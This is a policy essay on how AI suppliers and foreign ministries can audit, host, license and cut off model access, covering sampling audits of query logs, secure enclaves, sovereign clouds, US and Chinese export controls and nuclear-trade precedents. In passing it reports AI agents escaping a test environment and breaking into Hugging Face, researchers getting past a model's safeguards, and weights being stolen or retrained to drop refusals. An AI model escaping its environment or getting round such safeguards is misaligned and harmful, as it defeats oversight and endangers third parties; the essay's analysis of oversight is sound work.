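A complete inventory still wouldn't show how the buyer uses the weapons. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that Golden Sentry was set up to detect lost or diverted equipment, not misuse. It cited Guatemala, where security forces drove American-supplied jeeps past the offices of a UN-backed anti-corruption commission in 2018. In a separate 2022 report, the office found that the State and Defense departments couldn't show that they had investigated possible misuse of American weapons by Saudi Arabia and the United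 Arab Emirates in Yemen.

One problem is that the exporter does its own checking and often wants to keep the buyer as an ally. An independent auditor wouldn't have that conflict of interest. It would also have better evidence than one checking how rifles were used, because query logs record at least part of what the ministry did.

### How many queries must the auditor read?

An auditor who samples queries at random must read about 139,000 of them to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 20 forbidden queries on the same day. If the auditor reads a share *f* of all queries, they miss each forbidden query with probability 1 − *f* and miss all 20 with probability of about (1 − *f*)²⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%.

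The daily load shrinks quickly if the auditor can wait and the ministry keeps breaking the rules at the same rate.

| Time allowed for a 95% chance | Forbidden queries in that time | Queries to read per day | Reviewers, at three minutes a query |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 20 | 139,000 | 870 |
| 30 days | 600 | 5,000 | 31 |
| One year | 7,300 | 410 | 3 |

Finding something after a year would be much too late for the journalists in the file. But three reviewers cost little to employ, and a minister who expects them to find something within a year may decide the file isn't worth the risk.

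These figures assume that reviewers recognise every forbidden query they read. If they recognise only half, they must read 278,000 queries a day to keep the 95% chance. If they recognise one in ten, even reading all one million gives them only an 88% chance. The one-in-ten rate may be closer to the truth when the forbidden query is a request for a table of someone's travel dates.

The pattern is easier to see when the auditor reads everything one official wrote that day. Suppose that each day the auditor picks 50 of the ministry's 5,000 officials at random and reads all 10,000 of their queries. If a single official is compiling the file, the auditor has a 1% chance of picking that person on any one day and about a 97% chance over a year. Again, the ministry can defeat this by dividing the work among several people.

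A classifier saves much more labour. If it wrongly flags one legitimate query in a thousand, the auditor needs to read only about 150 randomly chosen alerts for the same 95% chance, which is a day's work for one person. The auditor should still read some unflagged queries to learn what the classifier misses.

All of this fails if the ministry can doctor the log. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested a related trick, in which a developer shows the auditor a model's response to a different input. Access to the model's internal workings helped the simulated auditors detect the swap more than extra data or computing power did. An auditor of the ministry should likewise take its sample directly from the server that answers the queries, not from a copy the ministry prepared.

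### The OpenMined trial

A small trial has shown that a government and an AI company can run a test together while each keeps its material secret. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, organised it with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, which has since become the AI Security Institute. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe the design:

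- Anthropic supplied a model, whose weights the institute couldn't see.
- The institute supplied questions and answers about biology, which Anthropic couldn't see.
- Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code, and both sides had to approve it.
- A secure enclave ran the test and issued certificates proving that it had run only the approved code.

Once everything was in the enclave, the test took less than two hours. However, it only simulated secrecy, because the model was GPT-2, which OpenAI published in 2019, and the biology questions were also public.

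An auditor could check the ministry's use this way with an enclave that holds the ministry's queries and the supplier's classifier and reports only a total. But live government traffic is much harder to handle than a fixed list of questions. The log grows by a million queries a day, frontier models are far larger than GPT-2, and people can't approve every computation by hand. Beers and Toner expect that fitting the largest models will take significant engineering work, though they consider the basic research problems solved. The enclave would also have the hardware weaknesses that researchers exposed in 2025.

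A further problem is that a ministry with something to hide would have a reason to tamper with its own questions. The institute had no such reason, because it wanted an accurate result. In an earlier OpenMined pilot, outside researchers studied the video site Dailymotion without seeing its data and found that its algorithm didn't disproportionately promote suggestive videos. But Dailymotion had to approve their question first. A ministry with the same right could refuse to let anyone count the queries that mention journalists.

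Ben Bucknall, Robert Trager and Michael Osborne call the general problem "mutual privacy" in *Ensuring Mutual Privacy Is Necessary for Effective External Evaluation of Proprietary AI Systems* (2025). Developers want to protect their models and evaluators want to protect their tests, and the paper argues that current methods neglect evaluators' privacy in particular. An auditor of the ministry would also need to keep its tests secret, because officials who knew which words or patterns it searched for could avoid them.

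### Evaluators inside AI companies

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators much deeper access to the companies' own models and safety work, but not to customers' use of the models. METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, has had the closest access at Anthropic. Six of its staff received company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic calls the access "employee-like" and says METR will publish its risk assessments, though Anthropic can require some redactions.

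In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization examines an agreed part of OpenAI's work, and OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports.

The new terms improve on earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access only to Anthropic's internal risk report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it didn't, and it redacted nothing. OpenAI was more restrictive after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers were limited to six days in OpenAI's offices and seven agreed questions, and couldn't query the main model involved.

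Evaluators with this access could one day audit a supplier's promise not to read queries. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors verify companies' claims about safety and security, including how they protect user data. It defines four levels of assurance and describes the top two as infeasible for now. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and a ministry that fears the supplier will secretly cooperate with its home government needs that level. The ministry would also need continuous checks, because a software change can make an audit's conclusions out of date within days.

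### Whose courts and spies can reach the auditor?

An American auditor, such as METR, would be a poor choice for the ministry. A prosecutor who couldn't get plaintext from the supplier could subpoena the auditor's notes, which would contain the most sensitive queries and explanations of them. A local firm would be safer from American courts, but the minister could threaten its licence or its staff.

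A firm from a neutral country avoids some of this pressure, but a foreign intelligence service could still control it. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries during and after the Cold War. In 2020 journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged many of its machines.

Security clearance gives the recipient state a second way to control the auditor. Its intelligence service will insist on vetting anyone who reads secret queries, and could reject every candidate who seems too independent. To limit this, the supplier and the recipient could agree on a list of reviewers in advance and appoint them for fixed terms, with neither side able to dismiss a reviewer alone. The supplier would still have to accept that the recipient's intelligence service had vetted them all.

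Only a treaty could reliably protect the auditor from court orders. American law makes the archives of certain international organisations inviolable, but only if the United States takes part in the organisation and the President designates it. The President can also withdraw that status, and a private auditor can't qualify for it. The recipient would need to grant similar immunity, or its own police could seize the auditor's notes to learn what the auditor had found. However, immunity might leave a ministry unable to sue the auditor if the ministry's secrets leaked.

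Money is a more ordinary threat to independence. An auditor that depends on the ministry's fees has a reason to overlook awkward queries, and one that depends on the supplier may be too quick to find violations by the ministry or too forgiving of the supplier's own. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, that people wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, and that payment models make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. The ministry and the supplier could pay several years' fees in advance into a fund that neither controls.

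Spies are harder to keep out of an auditing operation. In the 1990s UN inspectors in Iraq used eavesdropping equipment to look for hidden weapons. The Washington Post reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used the inspection operation, without the UN's knowledge, to listen to Iraqi military communications. An AI auditor would be at least as tempting to intelligence agencies, especially if one firm served 20 governments and kept all their flagged queries in one place. Its reviewers should therefore work separately for each government, read the text on the ministry's premises and take no copies away. A spy among them could then steal only what one person can remember, though that might include the name of an informant.

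## Does hosting the model in the recipient's country settle the matter?

Local hosting doesn't by itself keep queries confidential, because the company that runs the servers can usually read them, and in many "local" data centres that company is still foreign. A ministry can prevent any foreign company from reading its queries by running the model itself, either as an air-gapped copy or with open weights. But then the supplier can't see any of the queries, including those that break its use restrictions.

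The table gives the usual terms of five arrangements, starting with the one that gives the recipient the least control.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can read queries | Who can update or stop the service | What the supplier can still enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional data centre | The foreign cloud company | The cloud company, and the supplier if it gets the logs | The cloud company and the supplier | All its rules, with classifiers, logs and suspension |
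| "Sovereign" cloud with separate management | The cloud company's local subsidiary | The subsidiary's staff | The subsidiary, using its parent's software | Most of its rules, through the subsidiary |
| Cloud run by a local company under licence | The local company | The local company's staff | The local company, until updates stop or the licence ends | Whatever the local company agrees to check |
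| Air-gapped copy | The ministry, in encrypted form | The ministry | The ministry installs updates; the supplier can refuse to renew | Trained refusals, built-in classifiers and renewal |
| Open weights | The ministry | The ministry | The ministry | Almost nothing |

### Foreign-owned clouds

An ordinary regional data centre changes where queries are processed but little else. The cloud company still decrypts each query, runs the safety checks and remains under its own government's authority.

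Amazon went further with the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in January 2026 with a first site in Brandenburg, Germany. According to Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud puts data, operations, and oversight inside the EU*, Amazon is investing €7.8 billion in it and designed it to run independently of its other clouds. EU residents operate it, and Amazon plans to use only EU citizens in future. But Amazon owns all of it through German subsidiaries, so Meinhardt and colleagues consider its legal protection narrower than that of a cloud with a local operator. Amazon's *AWS Launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and Announces Expansion Across Europe* names five new members of the cloud's advisory board, three of whom are Amazon employees.

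The separation should stop an engineer in Seattle from looking at the ministry's data, and the European managers could contest an American order before complying. It offers less protection against the order if that challenge fails.

Chavez (2026) reports in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* that Microsoft keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if a government forces the company to stop serving Europe. The code could keep the cloud running, but a ministry that relied on OpenAI's models would also need permission to keep using OpenAI's weights.

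Keeping everything in one country also creates a physical risk. In early 2026, Iranian strikes knocked out two of AWS's three data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and CNAS points out that the country's data rules had limited the use of backup capacity abroad.

### Clouds run by a local company

France has two clouds in which a local company runs American software. S3NS, majority-owned by the defence company Thales, runs Google's software, and Bleu, a joint venture of Orange and Capgemini, runs Microsoft's. Local staff control the administrator accounts, so Google and Microsoft can't simply log in. An American order would also have to go to a French company, which makes it harder to enforce but not necessarily impossible, because Thales, Orange and Capgemini all do business in the United States.

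Germany planned to get OpenAI's models through domestic hosting. In September 2025, SAP and OpenAI announced "OpenAI for Germany", a service for public employees that was due to start in 2026. SAP's German subsidiary Delos Cloud would run the service and handle the queries, but it would still depend on Microsoft for the cloud software and on OpenAI for new models.

The supplier has to rely on the local operator to enforce its rules, but the operator has little reason to report the interior ministry to an American company, especially if the ministry is a major customer or regulates the operator's industry.

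OpenAI has similar partnerships elsewhere. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 18 by June 2026, about half of them linked to OpenAI's data centre programme, Stargate. OpenAI adapts its models to local languages and needs, but its partners can't inspect or modify the underlying model. OpenAI also chose to shelve its British Stargate project, so a supplier can pull out without an order from its government.

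The French armed forces signed a framework agreement with Mistral in December 2025, with the models running on French infrastructure. This removes most of the conflict for France, because the supplier is French and subject to French courts. A Brazilian ministry using Mistral would still be dealing with a foreign company.

### Air-gapped copies

Google has sold an air-gapped version of Gemini since August 2025. Early customers included a technology agency of Singapore's defence ministry, and NATO bought Google's air-gapped cloud in November 2025. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, AWS has built a disconnected cloud for British intelligence agencies, and many other such systems are classified.

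The servers are on the customer's premises or in another secure building, and cleared local staff run them. When a new version comes out, staff carry the files in and install them. No query leaves the building, so the supplier has none to give an American court. This is the best confidentiality a ministry can get with a closed model, provided the system has no outside connection. Meinhardt and colleagues note doubts about how isolated some of these systems are.

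The supplier can no longer see how the customer uses the model. It wouldn't even know the total number of queries unless the ministry reported it. Anthropic was in a similar position with the Pentagon.

The supplier also loses the power to suspend the service. Microsoft could disable Unit 8200's subscriptions from its own offices, but a supplier can't switch off a disconnected server inside a defence ministry. If researchers discover a new jailbreak, the model on that server stays vulnerable until somebody installs an update.

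Third, the supplier loses some protection against theft of the weights. CNAS (2024) notes that developers of closed models invest vast resources in preventing such theft. In its own data centres, a supplier can limit how fast data leaves the building, which makes it hard to copy a file as large as the weights unnoticed. It loses this protection when the machine is in somebody else's building. At four bits per parameter, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

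Encryption and protected hardware make the weights harder to steal, but the cheap attacks on such hardware require physical access, and a ministry has unlimited physical access to its own servers. With a stolen attestation key, it might get the supplier's key server to release the weights to an unprotected machine. An honest ministry could also lose the weights to another country's spies, and its guards may be less capable than the supplier's.

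A ministry has a motive to steal the weights, since a stolen copy never expires and the ministry could retrain it to drop its refusals. The main deterrent is that the supplier, if it found out, would probably never sell the ministry another model. That matters much more to a government that depends on new versions than to one that expects to be cut off anyway.

### What still binds the recipient

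The refusals a supplier trains into a model work without any connection to the supplier. They are fairly useful against blunt requests, such as asking for a nerve agent recipe. They would do little about the ministry's file on journalists, because each request looks like routine office work. Officials could also rephrase a refused request 500 times without anyone outside noticing.

A safety classifier that the supplier seals in with the weights could block some requests automatically. But its alerts would go to the ministry, which may have ordered the forbidden work.

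Licence terms can forbid surveillance and give the supplier a right to inspect. These terms help honest officials, who can point to the contract when a superior asks for something forbidden. But a determined government can turn inspectors away. The supplier would have to discover the breach before it could sue, and the lawsuit would be slow even if the government had waived its immunity.

Periodic renewal gives the supplier more leverage. The supplier could make the software stop after 90 days unless the ministry installs a new signed licence. The ministry controls the system's clock and might set it back, so a tamper-resistant counter that stops the software after 90 million queries would be safer. Before each renewal, the supplier could demand an inspection or an auditor's report.

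But a 90-day licence is also a slow kill switch, because the ministry would lose its model within three months if Washington forbade renewal. A five-year licence would make the ministry much more secure but greatly reduce the supplier's influence. Under either licence, withholding renewal would not constrain a state that has extracted the weights or is content to run an old version.

### How far local models lag

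Customers who want more control often have to accept weaker or older models. According to Fröhlich and Söldner's *AWS Sovereign Cloud*, the new models Amazon announced for its European Sovereign Cloud in 2026 were Nova 2 Lite, one of its own smaller models, and open-weight models from Mistral and OpenAI. *AWS Bedrock*, a catalogue from the reseller EUrouter, lists the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 in AWS's ordinary European service. A ministry that insisted on the sovereign version would have had to do without Opus 5.5.

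The delay can be longer for air-gapped systems. Microsoft gave American intelligence agencies an isolated version of GPT-4 in May 2024, almost 14 months after OpenAI released the model. Suppliers now have ready-made products for air-gapped use, so the wait has probably shortened. But a ministry that installs a new version every six months will be about three months behind on average, even if the supplier delivers each release immediately.

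A year-old model is good enough for most translation and regulatory drafting. Being a year behind matters more in cyber defence, where attackers may be using newer models.

### The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would sort cloud services into four assurance levels and steer public bodies towards clouds under European control. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, presented it in June 2026 as part of a package meant to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems.

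| Level | Main conditions | Could an American-owned cloud qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A provider established in the EU, with its infrastructure and customer data there | Yes |
| 2 | Staff in the EU as well, and measures that prevent foreign access to data and foreign shutdowns | Perhaps, depending on how auditors apply the rule |
| 3 | European ownership and control, and staff who are EU citizens | Only if the Commission recognises the United States as a suitable partner |
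| 4 | No foreign control over the provider or its software | No |

Providers could declare for themselves that they meet level 1, while the higher levels would require an independent audit, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026). Level 1 would probably still exclude Chinese-owned clouds, because their owners would have to show that no law at home makes them report software flaws to the authorities before the flaws have been exploited. Chinese law requires such reports within 48 hours.

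Governments would assess the risks of their own services and choose a level for each. The higher levels are for work that helps preserve public order, including policing and border management, so the interior ministry could well need a higher level. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) explains that a foreign country could qualify for level 3 only if, among other conditions, it couldn't compel providers to disrupt their services. The United States would struggle to meet that condition after ordering Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June.

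The Act isn't law yet. The Commission proposed it on 3 June 2026, and the European Parliament presented a report on it in November, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) classed it as legislation in progress on 18 November. Parliament and the member states must still agree on a text. The Commission's budget plan includes a start-up period from 2028 to 2030.

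The Commission first points out that three non-European companies control more than 70% of the European cloud market, and that European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. It also argues that earlier remedies have disappointed. Stricter data protection improved contracts but did little to change who supplies the services, and keeping data in Europe met only some of the public sector's needs. Contracts can't override American orders, so the remaining option is to change who owns the provider, which the EU can do without the US government's consent.

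Chavez objects that ownership rules give only limited protection. A European company may still depend on American chips, software and AI models, and the US government can cut those off. American courts can also obtain the data if any American company can access it. Chavez warns that Europe could spend billions of euros and fall behind technologically for an uncertain return.

Other critics think the Act is too weak. Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, calculate that about 70% of public-sector activity would stay at level 1. They add that level 2 would still allow the big American companies' sovereign clouds and that the Act ignores hardware.

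Chavez's objection is more convincing about shutdowns than about confidentiality. A European operator with no American owner and little American business would have good grounds to refuse a demand for the ministry's queries, even if it used Nvidia chips. Installed chips would keep working after an export ban. A closed American model is a bigger problem, because its supplier could be forbidden to renew the licence. If auditors count the model as software, level 4 would exclude closed American models.

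The Act could also make it harder for suppliers to enforce their use restrictions. Under the European Commission's detailed criteria, data generated by using a service at level 2 or above may not leave the EU "in any case". Read literally, that could stop OpenAI from receiving even a safety signal in California. A supplier could instead employ European staff to handle the signals in Europe, but it would have to trust them to enforce its rules.

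### Open weights

With open weights, a ministry gets nearly all the confidentiality of an air-gapped copy, and no licence server can stop the model. But it needs its own computers and people who can run them. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of domestic infrastructure for government and other critical users at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

Many governments already build on open weights. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a post by consensusdrift, a co-author of CNAS's index of national AI projects, counts 50 language model projects. Of the 40 that disclose how they built their models, 23 used open weights for at least part of the work.

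The gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the task. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, did very well at programming but much worse at hacking. The figures below come from Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules* and from the British and American government tests that Woodward and Rogoyski describe.

| Test in July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
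|---|---|---|
| Frontend Code Arena, a ranking of web programming | First place, with 1,679 points | Claude Fable 5 was just behind |
| Running an attacker's code through 41 known browser-engine flaws | Succeeded on none | Succeeded on 20 on average |
| Completing a simulated attack on a corporate network | 1 attempt in 10 | 6 or 7 attempts in 10 |

The evaluators switched off the closed models' external safeguards for the hacking tests, so those models would have helped an ordinary customer less. However, closed suppliers have released stronger models since July, including Claude Fable 5.2 in November. For office work, a ministry might still hardly notice the difference between open and closed models. *Beyond the Binary*, a February 2026 paper on open-weight policy, already described the gap as "rapidly closing".

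Suppliers of open weights can't enforce use restrictions. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's Llama for military intelligence work. Meta replied that its licence forbade this. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, nobody can recall an open model's weights after release, and users can remove its safeguards with minimal effort.

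Open models also weaken the use restrictions on closed models. The interior ministry could send its 999,980 routine queries to an American supplier and run the other 20, which compile a file on journalists, through an open model on its own computers. That task doesn't require the best model. The supplier could then truthfully report that nobody had misused its service, even though the ministry had the file. Use restrictions on closed models therefore matter most for work that open models still do badly, such as advanced hacking.

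If the ministry ran an open model itself, it would replace one foreign dependence with another, since the strongest open models are Chinese. An offline copy sends nothing to Beijing, but a hidden backdoor could still distort its answers. A piece in Lawfare compares this dependence to the one created by China's telecoms exports, which left some countries relying on Chinese companies for networks they could no longer do without. Dependence on an open model is weaker because the ministry can keep the copy it has, though it would still need someone to publish the next version.

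### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public, including through open-source releases, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

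The draft favours the kind of access that is worse for recipient states. A foreign ministry could keep sending its queries to a Chinese company's servers without any export licence, while a copy of the model on its own premises might need one. If Beijing granted licences freely, little would change. If it refused them for the best models, governments would have to choose between an older open model and a hosted service whose queries Chinese security agencies can access.

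Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the technologies on the draft list in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). CNAS sees the draft as a possible shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open weights.

The US could also limit access to Chinese open-weight models, and in July 2026 it was reportedly considering doing so. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own lawful copies of the weights, and enough computing power to run them, instead of relying on a download site. A ministry that has stored Kimi K3 can use it for as long as its hardware lasts, but will fall further behind each year if no successor becomes available.

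## What can governments promise each other about use, disclosure and cut-off?

An American company can promise a foreign ministry uninterrupted service and secrecy only as far as the US government allows. If Washington orders the company to cut off a customer or hand over data, that order overrides the customer's contract. Chavez argues that only the US government can give reliable assurances, by limiting its own powers. A paper from the University of Surrey similarly advises governments to negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts.

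A usage policy binds only the customer that accepted it, such as a ministry. The recipient state can also commit its police, army and intelligence agencies, and can write that commitment into its own law.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an export control directive signed by the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The requirement covered allied governments and Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

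Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models kept working. The interior ministry could have sent its million daily queries to one of those, but any system it had built around Fable 5 would have stopped without warning.

The legal basis was shaky. The department relied on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a regulation about exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the position that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but the order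 lasted only 18 days, and courts rarely settle such questions that quickly.

The reason for the order is also disputed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic tested several weaker models and found that they could identify the same flaws. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, mentions two other theories: that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without the White House's permission, and that the administration was continuing its quarrel with Anthropic over military use. None of these explanations involves misconduct by an allied ministry, yet all allied ministries lost access.

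Washington restored access for Americans first. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. The exemption covered more than 100 companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls entirely, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. But the Commerce Department can withdraw access again when it sees fit, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) points out.

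Anthropic also promised to work more closely with the US government. It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show them its threat reports before publication. It didn't promise to hand over customers' queries, but if it suspected a foreign ministry of misusing Claude, US officials might hear about it before the ministry did, without any court order.

The allies mostly asked for better access. Leaders of some G7 countries reportedly discussed a "trusted partners" channel to restore service to vetted governments and companies, and EU officials later made a similar request. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that partners should help set the controls instead of having "something that gets imposed". The European Commission wanted talks with Anthropic about Mythos, but the Commission's spokesman said EU legislation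 was not up for negotiation.

### The International Criminal Court's email

American sanctions can threaten a foreign institution's computer services even when they target only one person. The United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. In May 2025, news outlets reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft-hosted email.

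Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court, not the company, had decided to disconnect Khan. It later corrected this testimony, after journalists reported that Microsoft had warned the court to cut him off or lose the service entirely. If that report is right, the court disconnected Khan, but Microsoft left it little choice.

A cut-off clause has to cover threats as well as completed shutdowns. Chavez gives a parallel from banking. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed cutting the Swiss bank MBaer off from the American financial system, and the next day MBaer dropped its appeal against losing its Swiss licence and went into liquidation. The Treasury never finalised the measure.

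### American licensing since June

The United States has no formal licensing system for AI models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary cooperation with developers and expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. But the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the June letter made it hard to believe that this cooperation was voluntary. Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and told officials who the partners were. The company launched the model more widely only after the administration approved, in early July.

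The think tank criticizes the administration, but the OpenAI episode supports its argument, since the company's chief executive publicly called the limited launch "bad news".

The administration finished a detailed framework in early August and kept it private. Axios couldn't establish whether foreign governments would count among the "trusted partners" who get models early (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed as unknown whether the framework forbids companies to share models with foreign governments. If it does, a recipient state that hasn't seen the framework can't negotiate an exception.

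Even Britain has lost some of its early access to American models. Its AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until an American review was complete, according to a Politico report carried in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The stated aim was to secure American systems first. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that the EU's cybersecurity agency had no access to Mythos 5.1 either. A government promised only eventual access could spend months defending its networks with older models.

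According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November removed the export category for AI model weights that the Biden administration had created. It also required licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The stated reason was the risk that buyers would divert the chips. Qualifying companies headquartered in the US don't need a licence in these five countries if the exporter reports the sale.

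A Brazilian ministry that wants to run a model on its own new chips may therefore need an American licence, while an American cloud company can bring the same chips into Brazil more easily. The exemption favours the hosting arrangement that gives the ministry less confidentiality, though it makes sense as a measure against smuggling. The rule took effect the day it was published, with public comments to follow.

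### Pledges of peaceful use in nuclear trade

Nuclear suppliers have asked their customers for a no-military-use pledge since the 1950s. The Statute of the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, contains an early version. A government that receives a reactor or fuel through the agency must promise that the help won't further any military purpose, and must accept inspections.

Under the Statute, inspectors can check that the promise is kept by visiting sites, seeing records and questioning the people who handle the material, but the agency's staff may not disclose industrial secrets they learn. If inspectors find a breach, the agency's board first asks the state to correct it and reports the matter to all members and the UN Security Council. The board can then suspend assistance and ask for the material back. An AI agreement could use a similar sequence.

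Most nuclear trade takes place directly between countries, under bilateral agreements. The United States calls its versions 123 agreements, after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. Since 1978, the law has required new agreements with states that have no recognised right to nuclear weapons to include these terms:

- The recipient may not use the supplies for any nuclear explosive or other military purpose.
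- The IAEA must be able to inspect all the recipient's nuclear activities, not only those that use American supplies.
- The recipient needs American consent before passing the material on, enriching it or separating plutonium from it.
- The United States can demand everything back if the recipient explodes a nuclear device or ends IAEA inspections.

India's 1974 nuclear test showed why these agreements had to be so explicit. Under a 1956 agreement, Canada supplied India with a research reactor, CIRUS, on the condition that India use it and its products only for peaceful purposes. The United States supplied heavy water, which the reactor needed to run, under a similar promise. Neither country secured a right to inspect. On 18 May 1974, India exploded a device made with plutonium from CIRUS and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

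India's argument was more plausible then than it sounds today, because the superpowers were studying the use of nuclear explosives to dig canals and release natural gas. Canada had warned India in 1971 that it would regard any explosion as a breach, but India never accepted that interpretation. Canada cut off nuclear cooperation after the test, but India kept the reactor and ran it until 2010.

The supplier countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 1978 guidelines closed the gap in the wording by requiring recipients to rule out any nuclear explosion, whatever its stated purpose. In 1992 the group made inspection of all of a recipient's nuclear activities a general condition of supply. But it exempted India in 2008 after heavy American lobbying, which shows that suppliers can waive even strict rules for a country they want as a partner.

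The same history includes a broken supply promise. In 1963 the United States agreed to fuel India's Tarapur power station for 30 years. The 1978 law added inspection conditions that India hadn't accepted, and the United States stopped supplying fuel in the early 1980s, after which France took over. American legislators saw the new conditions as a reasonable response to the 1974 test, while India believed a later Congress had rewritten a signed deal.

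India therefore asked for fuel guarantees when it negotiated a new agreement with the United States in 2008. The agreement supports an Indian fuel reserve, and if supplies fail, it commits the two countries to call on France, Russia and Britain to help restore them. But President George W. Bush told Congress that these commitments were political and not legally binding. A ministry offered a similar guarantee for an AI service should ask whether it is legally binding.

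Nuclear trade is a poor model for AI in other respects. A power station can run for a year or more on the fuel already in its reactor, and it can store spare fuel. A ministry that relies on hosted AI can't stockpile answers in advance, so it is far more vulnerable to a sudden cut-off. An air-gapped copy is closer to CIRUS, because it can keep running after the supplier withdraws support.

Violations of AI pledges are also much harder to prove than violations of nuclear ones. India announced its nuclear test, and seismologists around the world could detect it, but nobody outside the interior ministry would notice 20 queries about journalists. Governments can track the plutonium that a reactor produces, but they can't track a translated letter once an official has copied it into another document.

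### What current texts cover

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI. It commits its members to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, which could cover using it to compile a file on journalists. But it excludes national defence and lets members exempt activities that protect national security. It does not give countries a right to use each other's models, limit when access can be cut off, or bar one government from reading another's queries.

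Draft treaties from AI safety groups deal mainly with what states may build, so they offer little help to a ministry that wants to know who will read its documents. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, proposed an agreement led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs and track AI chips. It is meant to prevent the creation of superintelligence while leaving current, safer applications available. Andrea Miotti proposed another treaty against superintelligence in June 2026. Froman calls it "rather draconian".

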